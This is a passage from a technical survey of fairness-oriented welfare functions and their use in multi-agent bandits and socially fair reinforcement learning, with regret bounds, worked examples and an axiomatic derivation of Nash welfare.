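Adding two bystanders, C and D, who never use the machine and always have a utility of 1 each, raises B's share under Gini welfare from nothing to half an hour. For four agents, Gini welfare sorts the utilities from lowest to highest, weights them by 7, 5, 3 and 1, and divides the sum by 16. If A has the whole hour, the sorted utilities are 0, 1, 1 and 10, and the score is 18/16. If A and B split the hour equally, the utilities are 1, 1, 1 and 5, and the score is 20/16, the highest of any split. If C and D had 100 each instead, A would get the whole hour again. Nash welfare splits the hour equally in both cases.

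The gap between A's weight and B's explains both results. Two poor bystanders who rank between A and B make B's weight seven times A's, which outweighs the five units A gives up for each unit B gains. Two rich bystanders take the top ranks and leave A and B with nearly equal weights of 5 and 7. As more rich bystanders join, the comparison between A and B gets closer to a plain total.

Moulin considers this dependence on bystanders a reason to avoid such functions. A designer who uses one must decide who belongs to the group before settling even a small question, because adding someone with no stake in it can change the answer. With a function that ignores bystanders, she can safely include everyone who might be affected. One can also defend the dependence, because someone who cares about relative position will think B's poverty matters more when everybody else is well above B. But the weights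 in Gini welfare only partly reflect that view. They depend on how many agents rank between A and B, so B gets more help when C and D are slightly richer than B than when they are far richer than both A and B.

### Properties by function

The last table shows which of these properties each function has. The entries for the utilitarian sum, leximin, Nash welfare and alpha-fairness follow Moulin, and those for the Gini family follow from Weymark's definition with positive, strictly decreasing weights. "Positive only" means that the property holds as long as every agent has more than zero, which Nakamura and Kaneko's origin is meant to ensure. All the functions are impartial, and none changes its ranking when everyone's units change together. The fourth and fifth columns show whether the ranking stays the same under the two changes tested on the machine, changing one agent's units and adding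 the same amount to everyone.

| Function | Efficiency | Equity | One agent's units | Common shift | Ignores bystanders | Allows negative utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Minimum welfare | no | two agents only | no | yes | no | yes |
| Leximin | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 minus the Gini index | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
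| Gini welfare | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes, as a sorted sum |
| Generalized Gini welfare | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Nash welfare | positive only | positive only | yes | no | positive only | no |
| Alpha-fairness, α ≠ 1 | positive only | positive only | no | no | positive only | no |

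## Choosing for a group among options with unknown payoffs

The designer in the machine example knew what each agent earned per hour. Without that knowledge, someone has to learn the payoffs by trying the options, and each trial of a poor option gives the group less than a better one would have. The simplest model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A learner faces $K$ options, called arms. In each of $T$ rounds it picks one and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. It starts without knowing any option's average reward, and in each round it learns only about the option it picked.

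Regret in this setting is the gap between the best option's average payoff and the average payoff of the option the learner picks, summed over all $T$ rounds. If regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Good algorithms keep regret near $\sqrt T$ whatever the payoffs, and no algorithm can guarantee a slower rate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, as most of the bounds below do, that is a total loss of 100 over 10,000 rounds.

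### One choice for several agents

*Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hossain, Micha and Shah, 2021) extends the problem to a group. Each option gives each of $n$ agents a separate random reward, and the average $\mu_{ik}$ that agent $i$ gets from option $k$ is unknown. The learner picks one option for everybody, as when a conference decides how to review papers, and then observes every agent's reward. The agents may disagree about which option is best, so the learner looks for a mix $p$, which picks option $k$ with probability $p_k$ and gives agent $i$ an expected utility of $\sum_k p_k\mu_{ik}$.

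In one example, four agents get 1 from the first option and 0 from the second, and six agents get the reverse. Always picking the second option maximises the utilitarian sum. Nash welfare is zero if the learner always picks the same option, and highest when it picks the first 40% of the time.

A mix can also win when no agent ever gets zero. Suppose option 1 pays two agents (0.9, 0.1) on average and option 2 pays them (0.3, 0.6). The utilitarian sum favours option 1, by 1.0 to 0.9. The products are 0.09 and 0.18. If the learner picks option 1 with probability $p$, the product is

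$$(0.3+0.6p)(0.6-0.5p),$$

which peaks at $p=0.35$ with utilities of (0.51, 0.425) and a product of 0.217. Gini welfare favours a mix too. It is 0.30 for option 1, 0.375 for option 2, and 0.46 at $p=3/11$, where the two agents are equal.

The right probabilities here depend on all four averages, and the learner must keep using both options, whereas in an ordinary bandit it only needs to identify the best one. Scoring each draw with the welfare function and running an ordinary bandit algorithm on the scores would not work, because the learner would end up with the best single option.

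Hossain and colleagues use the product, so with $W(p)=\prod_i\sum_k p_k\mu_{ik}$ the regret is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^T\Big(\max_p W(p)-W(p_t)\Big),$$

where $p_t$ is the mix that the learner used in round $t$.

### Learning the mix

Explore-First, the simplest of Hossain and colleagues' three algorithms, tries each of the $K$ options $L$ times, then keeps to the mix with the highest estimated Nash welfare. The trials add at most $KL$ to the regret. After them, the error in each agent's average payoff is about $1/\sqrt L$. Across $n$ agents the errors can add up to $n/\sqrt L$, and the learner may lose that much in every remaining round. Over $T$ rounds, the sum $KL+nT/\sqrt L$ is smallest when $L$ is about $(nT/K)^{2/3}$, which gives a regret of about $n^{2/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For 10,000 rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is about 464, while $\sqrt T$ is 100.

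Epsilon-Greedy spreads its trials over the rounds. In round $t$, with a probability that falls as $t^{-1/3}$, it tries the next option in a fixed rotation. Otherwise it plays the best mix according to its current estimates. It has the same regret bound but does not require $T$ in advance.

The third algorithm is optimistic. It adapts the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which gives options a bonus for being uncertain, and works as follows:

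1. Pick each option once.
2. For each option $k$, compute every agent's average reward so far, $\hat\mu_{ik}$, and a bonus $r_k$ proportional to $\sqrt{\log(nKt)/m_k}$, where $m_k$ counts how often the learner has picked the option.
3. Find the mix that maximises the estimated Nash welfare plus $\alpha_t\sum_k p_k r_k$.
4. Draw an option from this mix, record everyone's reward, and return to step 2.

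The method works because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 never changes by more than the sum of the changes in its factors. With high probability, the error in a mix's estimated welfare is therefore at most $n\sum_k p_kr_k$. If $\alpha_t=n$, every mix's score in step 3 is then at least its true welfare. The chosen mix scored at least as high as the best mix, so its true welfare is below the best mix's by at most twice its own bonus. A mix with a large bonus relies on options that the learner has rarely tried, and playing it shrinks the bonus.

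The resulting regret is $nK\sqrt T$. Choosing $\alpha_t=\sqrt{12nK\log(nKt)}$ instead gives $\sqrt n\,K^{3/2}\sqrt T$, which is better when there are more agents than options. Both grow with $T$ at the best possible rate. The weak point is the computation in step 3. The logarithm of Nash welfare is concave, so standard methods can maximise it quickly, but adding the bonus to the product destroys the concavity. Hossain and colleagues left a fast implementation as an open problem.

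Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen (2022), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*, solved it by moving the bonus inside the product. Their algorithm raises each agent's estimated average to an optimistic value,

$$U_{ik}=\min(\hat\mu_{ik}+w_{ik},\,1),\qquad w_{ik}=\sqrt{\frac{12(1-\hat\mu_{ik})\,\ell}{m_k}}+\frac{12\,\ell}{m_k},$$

where $\ell$ is a logarithmic term, and then maximises ordinary Nash welfare on these values. The bonus is small when the estimate is close to 1. That is enough for a tight bound, because if many agents expect much less than 1 even on the optimistic values, the product is close to zero under every mix and there is almost nothing to lose.

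| Algorithm | Regret | Needs $T$ in advance | Fast to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-First | $(nKT^2\min\{n,K\})^{1/3}$ | yes | yes |
| Epsilon-Greedy | $(nKT^2\min\{n,K\})^{1/3}$ | no | yes |
| UCB, Hossain and colleagues | $K\sqrt{nT\min\{n,K\}}$ | no | no known method |
| UCB, Jones and colleagues | $\sqrt{nKT}+nK$ | no, after a small change | yes |
| Second algorithm, Jones and colleagues | $\sqrt{KT}+n^2K$ | yes | no known method |

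Jones and colleagues compared the two UCB algorithms over 500,000 rounds on random problems in which most average rewards were close to 1. With 4 agents and 2 options, the regrets were nearly equal, at 1,806 for the new algorithm and 1,832 for the old. The new algorithm had clearly lower regret with 20 agents and 4 options (15,322 against 21,655) and with 80 agents and 8 options (9,966 against 12,874). In the smallest problem, it did worse at first because its optimistic values were all at the cap of 1 for about 7,500 rounds, so it picked options at random. It had the lower regret from about round 25,000.

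### The product and its root

Although the problem is harder with 80 agents than with 20, regret is lower in these results because the product is smaller. The best mix had an average product of 0.64 with 20 agents and 0.08 with 80. The new algorithm lost about 5% of the best attainable welfare with 20 agents and about 25% with 80.

This effect can make a regret bound meaningless. If no option gives any of twenty agents a utility above 0.5, the product of their utilities never exceeds one in a million, and a learner that picks the worst option a million times has a total regret below 1. The geometric mean, the product's $n$-th root, avoids this because it stays on the scale of individual utilities. The same mix of options maximizes both objectives when each option's average payoffs are fixed.

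Maximizing the geometric mean of the agents' payoffs instead of their product affects how fast a learner can improve. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) gives an algorithm for the geometric mean. With $K$ options and $n \ge 2$ agents, its regret over $T$ rounds is $K^{2/n}\,T^{(n-1)/n}$ plus a term that does not grow with $T$. The paper also proves that no algorithm can guarantee slower growth in $T$. Regret grows as $\sqrt T$ with two agents, $T^{2/3}$ with three and $T^{0.9}$ with ten. To halve the average loss per round, a learner therefore needs four times as many rounds with two agents and 1,024 times as many with ten.

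The cause is the slope of the root near zero. If every other agent has a utility of 1, the geometric mean is $u^{1/n}$, where $u$ is the remaining agent's utility, and its slope is

$$\frac1n\,u^{-(n-1)/n},$$

which grows without limit as $u$ approaches zero. The slope of the product is never more than 1. An error too small for the learner to detect can therefore cost a great deal of geometric mean and almost no product.

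The proof that no algorithm can do better uses this situation. Every agent but one always gets 1. The remaining agent gets nothing from any option except one, which gives it an average reward of $K/T$. With four agents, $K = 10$ options and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, that average is 0.001. A learner that tries all the options equally picks the good one about 1,000 times and can expect a single reward from it, which is too little to identify it reliably. It can do no better than keep choosing equally among the options, which gives the agent an average of 0.0001. The geometric mean is then 0.1 instead of 0.178, a loss of about 778 over the whole run. If welfare is measured by the product instead, the loss is 9.

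This worst case arises only when some agent does badly under every option. Zhang and colleagues note that $\sqrt T$ is possible in the classic hard case for bandits, where all the averages are close to one half. A designer could also avoid the steep region by adding a constant to every reward, but that changes which mix is best, as it did on the machine.

Zhang and colleagues also put the optimism inside the welfare function, but their bonus contains $\sqrt{\hat\mu_{ik}/m_k}$ instead of the $\sqrt{(1-\hat\mu_{ik})/m_k}$ used by Jones and colleagues. Their bonus is smallest for agents with very low estimates, where precision matters most for the geometric mean. With a standard bonus that ignores the estimate, their analysis gives only a regret bound of order $T^{(2n-1)/(2n)}$, or $T^{0.95}$ for ten agents.

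### Payoffs that follow no fixed pattern

So far each option's average payoffs have stayed the same. In the adversarial version, the payoffs in each round can be anything. Regret compares the learner's total welfare with that of the best fixed mix of options, where welfare is calculated from each round's actual payoffs and then summed. Zhang and colleagues proved that no algorithm has sublinear regret in this setting if it sees only the payoffs of the option it picked. In their proof, the second of two agents receives a payoff of 1 in every round, and the first agent's payoffs are drawn from one of two distributions.

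| First agent's payoffs from options 1 and 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Second distribution | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

Under both distributions, option 1 pays in 40% of the rounds and option 2 in 50%, so a learner that sees one option at a time cannot tell the distributions apart. But the best mix depends on how often the options pay in the same round. It picks option 1 with probability 0.2 under the first distribution and about 0.31 under the second. Any such learner therefore loses at least $T/2000$ under one of the two.

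This result arises because the function is non-linear, not because of the steep slope near zero. Zhang and colleagues prove the same impossibility for the product, which is also non-linear, with a more involved construction in which both agents' payoffs vary. For a linear function such as the utilitarian sum, only the 40% and the 50% would matter, and the two distributions would have the same best mix.

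The impossibility result no longer applies if the learner sees, after each round, the payoffs every option would have given. Zhang and colleagues then obtain a regret of $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ for the geometric mean, which does not depend on the number of agents. After each round, their algorithm adjusts the mix of options in the direction that would have raised welfare, with a penalty that keeps every probability above zero. Welfare can be extremely sensitive to an option's probability only when that probability is tiny, and the penalty keeps the algorithm's steps small there. The bound holds for any concave welfare function with values between 0 and 1 that never falls when an agent gains, including Gini welfare.

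### Generalized Gini bandits

Generalized Gini welfare is piecewise linear, so an error in one agent's utility changes it by at most the largest weight times the error. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues studied it in *Multi-objective Bandits* (2017), before the work on Nash welfare began. They treat the parties as competing objectives and write the problem in costs, with the largest weight on the highest cost. Replacing each reward $r$ with a cost of $1-r$ makes minimising their function equivalent to maximising generalized Gini welfare.

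If the averages were known, a linear program would give the best mix, which never needs more options than there are objectives. Their learning algorithm takes small steps towards it instead. In each round it:

1. draws an option from the current mix and updates that option's average costs;
2. ranks the objectives by their estimated cost under the mix, which fixes the weight of each;
3. moves probability towards the options with the lowest weighted cost, in a step proportional to $1/\sqrt t$;
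4. resets the mix so that every option keeps a minimum probability, which also shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$.

The minimum matters because the ranking relies on estimates. Without it, the learner could drop an option after a few bad early draws, before measuring it properly.

The regret per round falls as $1/\sqrt T$, so total regret grows as $\sqrt T$, however many objectives there are. The guarantee for Gini welfare therefore does not worsen with each extra agent, as it does for the geometric mean. It applies only once $T$ passes a threshold that depends on the problem. It also covers the average costs of the whole run, whereas Hossain and colleagues score the mix in every round. A learner that used option 1 for the first half of the run and option 2 for the second half would do as well on the whole-run measure as one that mixed them evenly throughout, but worse on the per-round measure.

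Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared the algorithm with a method that solved the linear program afresh in every round, using random problems with 5 or 20 options and 5 or 10 objectives. The other method did better in roughly the first 5,000 rounds of the harder problems but needed far more computation. They also tested both on an electric battery, where the options were strategies for controlling the cells and the 12 objectives concerned the cells' charge, temperature and ageing. Both learned mixes of strategies that did much better than any single strategy.

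### When each round brings a new agent

Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, use Nash welfare for a different kind of group. In a drug trial, each round's choice affects only the patient who arrives in that round. The agents are the $T$ patients, and "Nash regret" is the average benefit of the best drug, $\mu^*$, minus the geometric mean of the patients' expected benefits:

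$$\mathrm{NR}_T=\mu^*-\Big(\prod_{t=1}^T \mathbb E[\mu_{I_t}]\Big)^{1/T},$$

where $I_t$ is the drug that patient $t$ receives. The same drug is best for every patient, so a mix has no advantage here. The conflict is between early patients, who bear the cost of testing, and later ones, who benefit from it. Ordinary average regret ignores how this cost is spread.

Barman and colleagues show that the standard UCB algorithm has no useful guarantee on this measure. If an algorithm starts by trying each drug once in a fixed order and one drug is useless, the patient who gets that drug has an expected benefit of zero, which makes the geometric mean for the whole group zero. Barman and colleagues' algorithm starts by choosing drugs at random, so with $k$ drugs even the first patient has an expected benefit of at least $\mu^*/k$. For a million patients and two drugs, this phase covers about 101,000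 people. The algorithm then picks the drug with the highest $\hat\mu+4\sqrt{\hat\mu\log T/m}$, where $m$ is the number of patients who have received it.

A refined version of the algorithm has Nash regret of at most about $\sqrt{k\log T/T}$ per patient. This is close to the best possible, because a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so lower bounds on average regret also apply to Nash regret. The bound is consistent with the slow rates of Zhang and colleagues, even though there are now $T$ agents instead of a handful. Each patient's benefit has an exponent of only $1/T$ in the geometric mean, so giving a small fraction of patients a $k$-th of the best benefit lowers the mean only slightly.

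### Paying to look before choosing

In *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the learner can inspect some options before it assigns each agent a different one. For example, a taxi platform might send drivers to different zones. In each round, the platform probes a set of zones, sees the reward each driver would get in each of them that round, and then assigns drivers to maximise the product of their expected rewards. Probing takes time, so the more zones the platform probes, the larger the fraction of welfare it loses.

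Choosing what to probe is hard even when the learner knows the distributions, so the algorithm repeatedly adds the zone that seems to help most. This guarantees at least $39\%/\zeta$ of the best possible welfare, where $\zeta \geq 1$ measures how loose the algorithm's estimate is. For unknown distributions, Xu and colleagues give a regret bound of $\zeta(\sqrt{nKT}+nK)$, which is the rate of Jones and colleagues. The 39% guarantee alone would allow a constant loss in every round, and thus linear regret, so the sublinear bound requires the choice of probes to be much better than the guarantee ensures.

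In tests with 12 drivers and 8 zones over 3,000 rounds, the regret was 60% lower than when the same probes preceded a random assignment. When rewards could take several values, it was 65% lower than for the algorithm of Jones and colleagues, which does not probe. Part of that 65% difference arises because regret is measured against an ideal algorithm that may probe. An algorithm that never probes therefore does worse than the ideal wherever probing helps, even after it has learned every average reward.

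### Learning from comparisons alone

People often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to rate either. In *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026), the learner shows two options in each round and learns only which one each user prefers. The paper assumes that each user has a favourite that beats every other option more than half the time. It defines a user's utility from an option as twice the probability that the option beats the favourite, so the favourite itself has utility 1.

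Regret then grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}\min(K,n)^{1/3}$. To measure how much a user likes an option, the learner must show it against that user's favourite, which may be worthless to everybody else. These comparisons drive the product towards zero, but the learner can't find the best mix without them. Two algorithms match the $T^{2/3}$ rate. Both first identify the favourites, then follow the pattern of Explore-First or Epsilon-Greedy. The optimistic method therefore loses the advantage it has in the ordinary group bandit. Ahmed and Ghasemi conjecture that the same limit applies to generalized Gini welfare.

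They tested the algorithms with ten users and ten options, comparing them with one that maximises the utilitarian sum and one that picks a random user's favourite in each round. They ran two versions of the utilitarian algorithm and report the better result on each measure.

| Algorithm | Nash regret (product) | Utility of worst-off user | Gini index | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore, then commit | 202 | 70,546 | 0.118 | 110,179 |
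| Epsilon-greedy | 216 | 71,798 | 0.116 | 109,633 |
| Utilitarian | 405 | 47,101 | 0.200 | 113,473 |
| Random user's favourite | 577 | 73,568 | 0.088 | 100,076 |

Compared with the utilitarian approach, the first algorithm reduced mean utility by 3% and left the worst-off user 50% better off. Picking a random user's favourite protected the worst-off user slightly more but reduced mean utility by 12%.

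### Rewards with several dimensions

Wang and Xu (2026) study a setting with no central learner in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*. Each agent picks its own options and receives a reward with several components, such as speed and cost, which it weighs by its own preferences. The agents share estimates with neighbours over a network whose links appear and disappear at random. An option's true value is its average reward across all agents, so each agent has to combine its neighbours' observations with its own.

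Wang and Xu give one algorithm for finding Pareto-optimal options and another for maximising the product of utilities. The first has regret of order $\log T$ and the second of order $T^{3/4}$. They attribute the gap to fairness, because agents with different preferences can pool less of what they observe. In experiments, the two algorithms improved on the baselines by roughly 100% and 50%, respectively.

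The gap between the two bounds overstates that loss. The $\log T$ bound depends on how far apart the options are. Its counterpart that holds for all problems, as the $T^{3/4}$ bound does, is $\sqrt T$. The targets also differ in difficulty, because a learner has no Pareto regret as long as it picks Pareto-optimal options, even ones that leave some agent with almost nothing. The $T^{3/4}$ bound is what one algorithm achieves, so a better algorithm might narrow the gap.

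## One policy for several parties in an unknown environment

In a bandit, a learner's choice in one round has no effect on its options in the next. A traffic controller has a harder task because each change of the lights affects which queues it will face a minute later. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of problem for one learner that acts on behalf of $n$ parties. They ask which welfare function the learner should maximise and how much welfare it loses while learning to do so.

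Each episode is a Markov decision process with $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions. The learner does not know the transition probabilities at first. At each step, party $i$ receives a reward $r_i(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. Party $i$'s utility under a policy $\pi$ is its expected total reward over the episode, $V^\pi(r_i)$, which lies between 0 and $H$. A welfare function $W(\pi;r)$ scores the policy given the parties' reward functions $r=(r_1,\dots,r_n)$.

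### Occupancy measures

If all the probabilities were known and the objective were to maximize the parties' total reward, the learner could work backwards, finding the best action for each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. This method fails for most other welfare functions, because the best action in one state depends on what the parties receive in other states.

Suppose an episode starts in state X or state Y with equal probability. In Y, party 1 always gets a point. In X, the learner chooses whether party 1 or party 2 gets the point. For X alone, an even split maximises the product of the parties' expected returns. Over the whole episode, however, that split gives party 1 an expected return of 0.75 and party 2 an expected return of 0.25, a product of about 0.19. Always choosing party 2 in X gives each party 0.5, a product of 0.25. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment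 for Fair Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that no set of per-step rewards adds up to the welfare of expected returns.

The usual remedy is to choose how often the learner visits each state and takes each action there, instead of choosing actions directly. The occupancy measure $q_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the learner is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. Each party's return is then a plain weighted sum,

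$$V^\pi(r_i)=\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_i(s,a).$$

In the example, let $u$ be the probability of being in X and choosing party 1. The returns are $0.5+u$ and $0.5-u$, and their product, $0.25-u^2$, is highest at $u=0$.

In a valid occupancy measure, the probabilities at the first step match the starting distribution, and the probability of being in a state at step $h+1$ equals the total probability of arriving there from step $h$. These conditions are linear, so maximising the utilitarian sum or the minimum welfare is a linear programme, and maximising the sum of logarithms is a concave programme. Standard methods solve both. Dividing $q_h(s,a)$ by its sum over actions then gives the policy.

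The average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure, and it gives every party the average of its two returns. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the full set, for discounted rewards, as the convex hull of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Averaging the policies' action probabilities can give different returns. Suppose a party gets a point only if the learner plays $a$ twice in a row, and that one policy always plays $a$ while another always plays $b$. A learner that tosses a coin at every step earns the point with probability one quarter, while averaging the two occupancy measures gives a probability of one half.

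### Four axioms

Mandal and Gan propose four conditions on $W$:

- Pareto optimality. If $V^{\pi}(r_i)\ge V^{\pi'}(r_i)$ for every party, and the inequality is strict for at least one, then $W(\pi;r)>W(\pi';r)$.
- Anonymity. Reordering the reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_n$ leaves $W(\pi;r)$ the same.
- Continuity. If $W(\pi_1;r)\ge W(\pi_2;r)\ge W(\pi_3;r)$, then some average of the occupancy measures of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ gives a policy with the same welfare as $\pi_2$.
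- Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality. If

$$\frac{V^{\pi_1}(r_i)}{V^{\pi_2}(r_i)}=\frac{V^{\pi'_1}(r'_i)}{V^{\pi'_2}(r'_i)}\quad\text{for every } i,$$

then $W(\pi_1;r)\ge W(\pi_2;r)$ exactly when $W(\pi'_1;r')\ge W(\pi'_2;r')$.

Pareto optimality and anonymity are other names for efficiency and impartiality. The last condition, the ratio axiom for short, makes the choice between two policies depend only on the factor by which each party's return changes. If a new policy doubles one party's return and halves another's, the choice must be the same whether the first party's return goes from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20.

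Mandal and Gan prove that if every state has at least four actions, any $W$ that meets all four axioms is an increasing function of Nash welfare, the product of the parties' returns. Strictly, their proof shows that $W$ and the product rank policies identically for any given reward functions. The increasing function could differ between sets of rewards, but this would not affect the choice of policy.

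### How the product follows

The proof moves from policies to lists of numbers and back:

1. Take two lists of positive numbers, $x$ and $y$, and let action $a$ always pay party $i$ the amount $x_i$ and action $b$ the amount $y_i$. Rank $x$ above $y$ if $W$ ranks "always $a$" above "always $b$". By the ratio axiom, the result does not depend on which actions one uses or what the others pay.
2. For each list $x$, find the equal return for everybody that ranks level with it, and call this number $F(x)$. It exists by continuity, since $x$ lies between a low equal list and a high one.
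3. Multiply each party's returns by a positive constant of its own. The ratios stay the same, so the ranking by $F$ does too. A theorem that Osborne published in 1976 then implies that $F$ is an increasing function of $\prod_i x_i^{c_i}$.
4. By anonymity, the exponents $c_i$ are all equal.
5. For any two policies, construct rewards under which "always $a$" and "always $b$" give the same returns as those policies. The ratio axiom carries the ranking over.

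Mandal and Gan adapt this argument from Nakamura and Kaneko, who also relied on Osborne's theorem. Mandal and Gan's contribution is to extend it to policies. They need occupancy measures for this because averaging the action probabilities of policies would not average their returns.

With two parties, the product follows without Osborne's theorem. The lists of returns (1, 2) and (2, 1) must rank equal because only the parties' names differ. Multiplying the first party's returns by 2 and the second's by 4 gives (2, 8) and (4, 4), which must also rank equal by the ratio axiom. Both have a product of 16. The same step connects any two pairs with equal products, and Pareto optimality ranks larger products above smaller ones. The argument extends to more parties by changing two returns at a time. It doesn't use continuity, so the other three axioms are enough when returns are positive.

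### What the ratio axiom excludes

Generalized Gini welfare with positive, strictly decreasing weights satisfies the other three axioms but violates the ratio axiom. Mandal and Gan show the violation in an example with one state and two actions. Action $a$ gives party 1 a reward of 1 and party 2 a reward of 0.25, and action $b$ gives them 0 and 0.75. Policy 1 plays each action half the time, and policy 2 plays $a$ three quarters of the time. Mandal and Gan then multiply party 2's rewards by four. The table shows returns per step and uses weights of 3/4 and 1/4 for Gini welfare.

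| | Returns, policy 1 | Returns, policy 2 | Gini welfare, 1 and 2 | Product, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.375) | 0.50 and 0.47 | 0.25 and 0.28 |
| Party 2's rewards times four | (0.5, 2) | (0.75, 1.5) | 0.88 and 0.94 | 1.00 and 1.13 |

In both rows, switching from policy 1 to policy 2 raises party 1's return by half and cuts party 2's by a quarter. Gini welfare is higher under policy 1 in the first row and under policy 2 in the second, while the product is higher under policy 2 in both. The example works for any two weights except 2/3 and 1/3, where the policies tie in both rows. The paper's replacement rewards for this case do not reverse the ranking, since policy 2 comes out ahead both times. But rescaling can reverse it with these weights, as the paper claims. Multiplying party 2's original rewards by 2 puts policy 2 ahead (0.75 to 0.67), and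 multiplying them by 8 puts policy 1 ahead (1.67 to 1.50).

The axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires more here than its name suggests. The name ordinarily means that the ranking of two policies does not depend on which other policies are available. Generalized Gini welfare satisfies that condition, because its ranking depends only on the two policies' lists of returns. It fails the axiom because changing one party's units can change the ranking.

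Equity is not itself an axiom, and Pareto optimality, anonymity and continuity do not favour an even spread, since the utilitarian sum satisfies all three and is indifferent to inequality. Nash welfare's preference for equality follows from the ratio axiom. Once (2, 8) ranks level with (4, 4), it must rank below (5, 5), which has the same total as (2, 8). The axioms therefore fix how averse to inequality the learner will be, without anyone having judged how averse it should be.

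Someone who thinks that the parties' returns are comparable in size should reject the ratio axiom. Mandal and Gan open with vaccine distribution, where they want vulnerable people to have priority. If vulnerability means that a dose does one group ten times as much good as it does another, that group's rewards are ten times as large, and the ratio axiom requires the learner to ignore the difference. The axiom is much easier to accept when each party has supplied its own ratings. Putting all the rewards between 0 and 1 doesn't make them comparable, since two scales can have the same end points and mean different things.

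A milder condition requires only that the ranking stay the same when all parties' units change by the same factor. Combined with Moulin's other axioms, it allows the whole alpha-fairness family. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) derives a weighted version of that family from similar axioms. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) avoids units without adopting the product. It works with the same set of occupancy measures but uses only how each party ranks the policies.

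A designer who accepts the milder condition still has to choose a value of $\alpha$. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build a short list of policies such that, for every $\alpha$, at least one comes close to the best attainable welfare. The algorithm finds the best policy for a very inequality-averse function, lowers the aversion until that policy falls too far short of the best attainable welfare, adds the best policy for that level of aversion, and repeats. The number of policies it needs grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards, but not with the number of parties.

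They tested it on sets of already trained policies. For ARMMAN, an Indian organisation whose health workers call mothers enrolled in a phone-based health programme, two policies reached at least 98% of the best welfare at every $\alpha$. In a simulated taxi service, one policy guaranteed only 66% of the best welfare, and three guaranteed 97%.

### Returns of zero

The uniqueness proof covers only strictly positive returns, but rewards in the model can be zero. Nash welfare then no longer satisfies the Pareto axiom. Mandal and Gan list the axiom as satisfied without mentioning this case.

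No other function does better, because the four axioms contradict each other once returns of zero are possible. By Pareto optimality, a function that met all four would rank $(\delta,3)$ above (0, 3) for any positive $\delta$. It would rank positive returns by their product, so any list without a zero would beat $(\delta,3)$ for a small enough $\delta$, and therefore also beat (0, 3). Consider averages of the occupancy measures of two policies with returns (1, 1) and (0, 2). Any average that gives the first policy some weight has no zero return, so it ranks above (0, 3), while the second policy alone ranks below (0, 3). No average ranks level with (0, 3), which violates continuity.

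This problem is less serious in practice than it seems. If one policy gives party 1 a positive reward and another gives party 2 a positive reward, an average of the two gives both a positive reward. The product is therefore zero under every policy only if some party cannot earn anything, and the designer can then leave that party out of the calculation. Later work avoids the problem by assumption. Kim and colleagues, for example, require strictly positive rewards.

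### At least one n-th of the minimum-welfare return

Besides the axioms, Mandal and Gan offer a guarantee. The policy that maximises Nash welfare gives each party at least $1/n$ of what it would get under the policy that maximises minimum welfare, as long as minimum welfare can be positive. Let $q^*$ be the Nash solution and $V_i(q)$ the return of party $i$ under occupancy measure $q$. Since the possible occupancy measures form a convex set, a small step from $q^*$ towards any other $q$ cannot raise the product. That gives

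$$\sum_i\frac{V_i(q)-V_i(q^*)}{V_i(q^*)}\le 0,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \sum_i\frac{V_i(q)}{V_i(q^*)}\le n.$$

The first inequality is the definition of proportional fairness. The terms in the second sum are nonnegative, so none can exceed $n$. The argument also proves a stronger result than the theorem, because $q$ can be any policy, including the one that is best for party $i$ alone. Moulin gives the same guarantee for convex sets of outcomes rather than policies.

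The factor of $1/n$ is tight. Mandal and Gan construct a problem with one state, where action $b$ gives everybody a small reward $\delta$ and action $a$ gives party 1 only $\delta^n$ and everybody else 1. Maximising minimum welfare means always playing $b$. With four parties and $\delta=0.01$, the Nash policy plays $a$ about 75% of the time. Party 1's reward per step falls from 0.01 to about 0.0025, the quarter that the guarantee allows, while the other three go from 0.01 to about 0.75. Most people would probably take that trade, but the guarantee gives a party little protection in a large group. Generalized Gini welfare has no such guarantee, since it could leave B with nothing on the machine.

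### Learning by optimistic planning

So far the learner has known how its actions change the state. When it doesn't, Mandal and Gan have it plan as if the environment were as favourable as the evidence allows. They assume at first that the learner knows the rewards, and later extend the method to unknown ones. In each episode, the learner:

1. estimates the probability of each next state from the transitions it has seen;
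2. collects all the transition models close to these estimates, with more room for state-action pairs it has rarely tried (the allowed distance shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits);
3. finds the model and policy that together give the highest welfare;
4. plays that policy for $H$ steps and updates its counts.

The regret argument follows the one for optimistic bandit algorithms. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the learner's loss in an episode is at most the gap between predicted and actual welfare. A large gap means the policy visited poorly known states, which improves the estimates.

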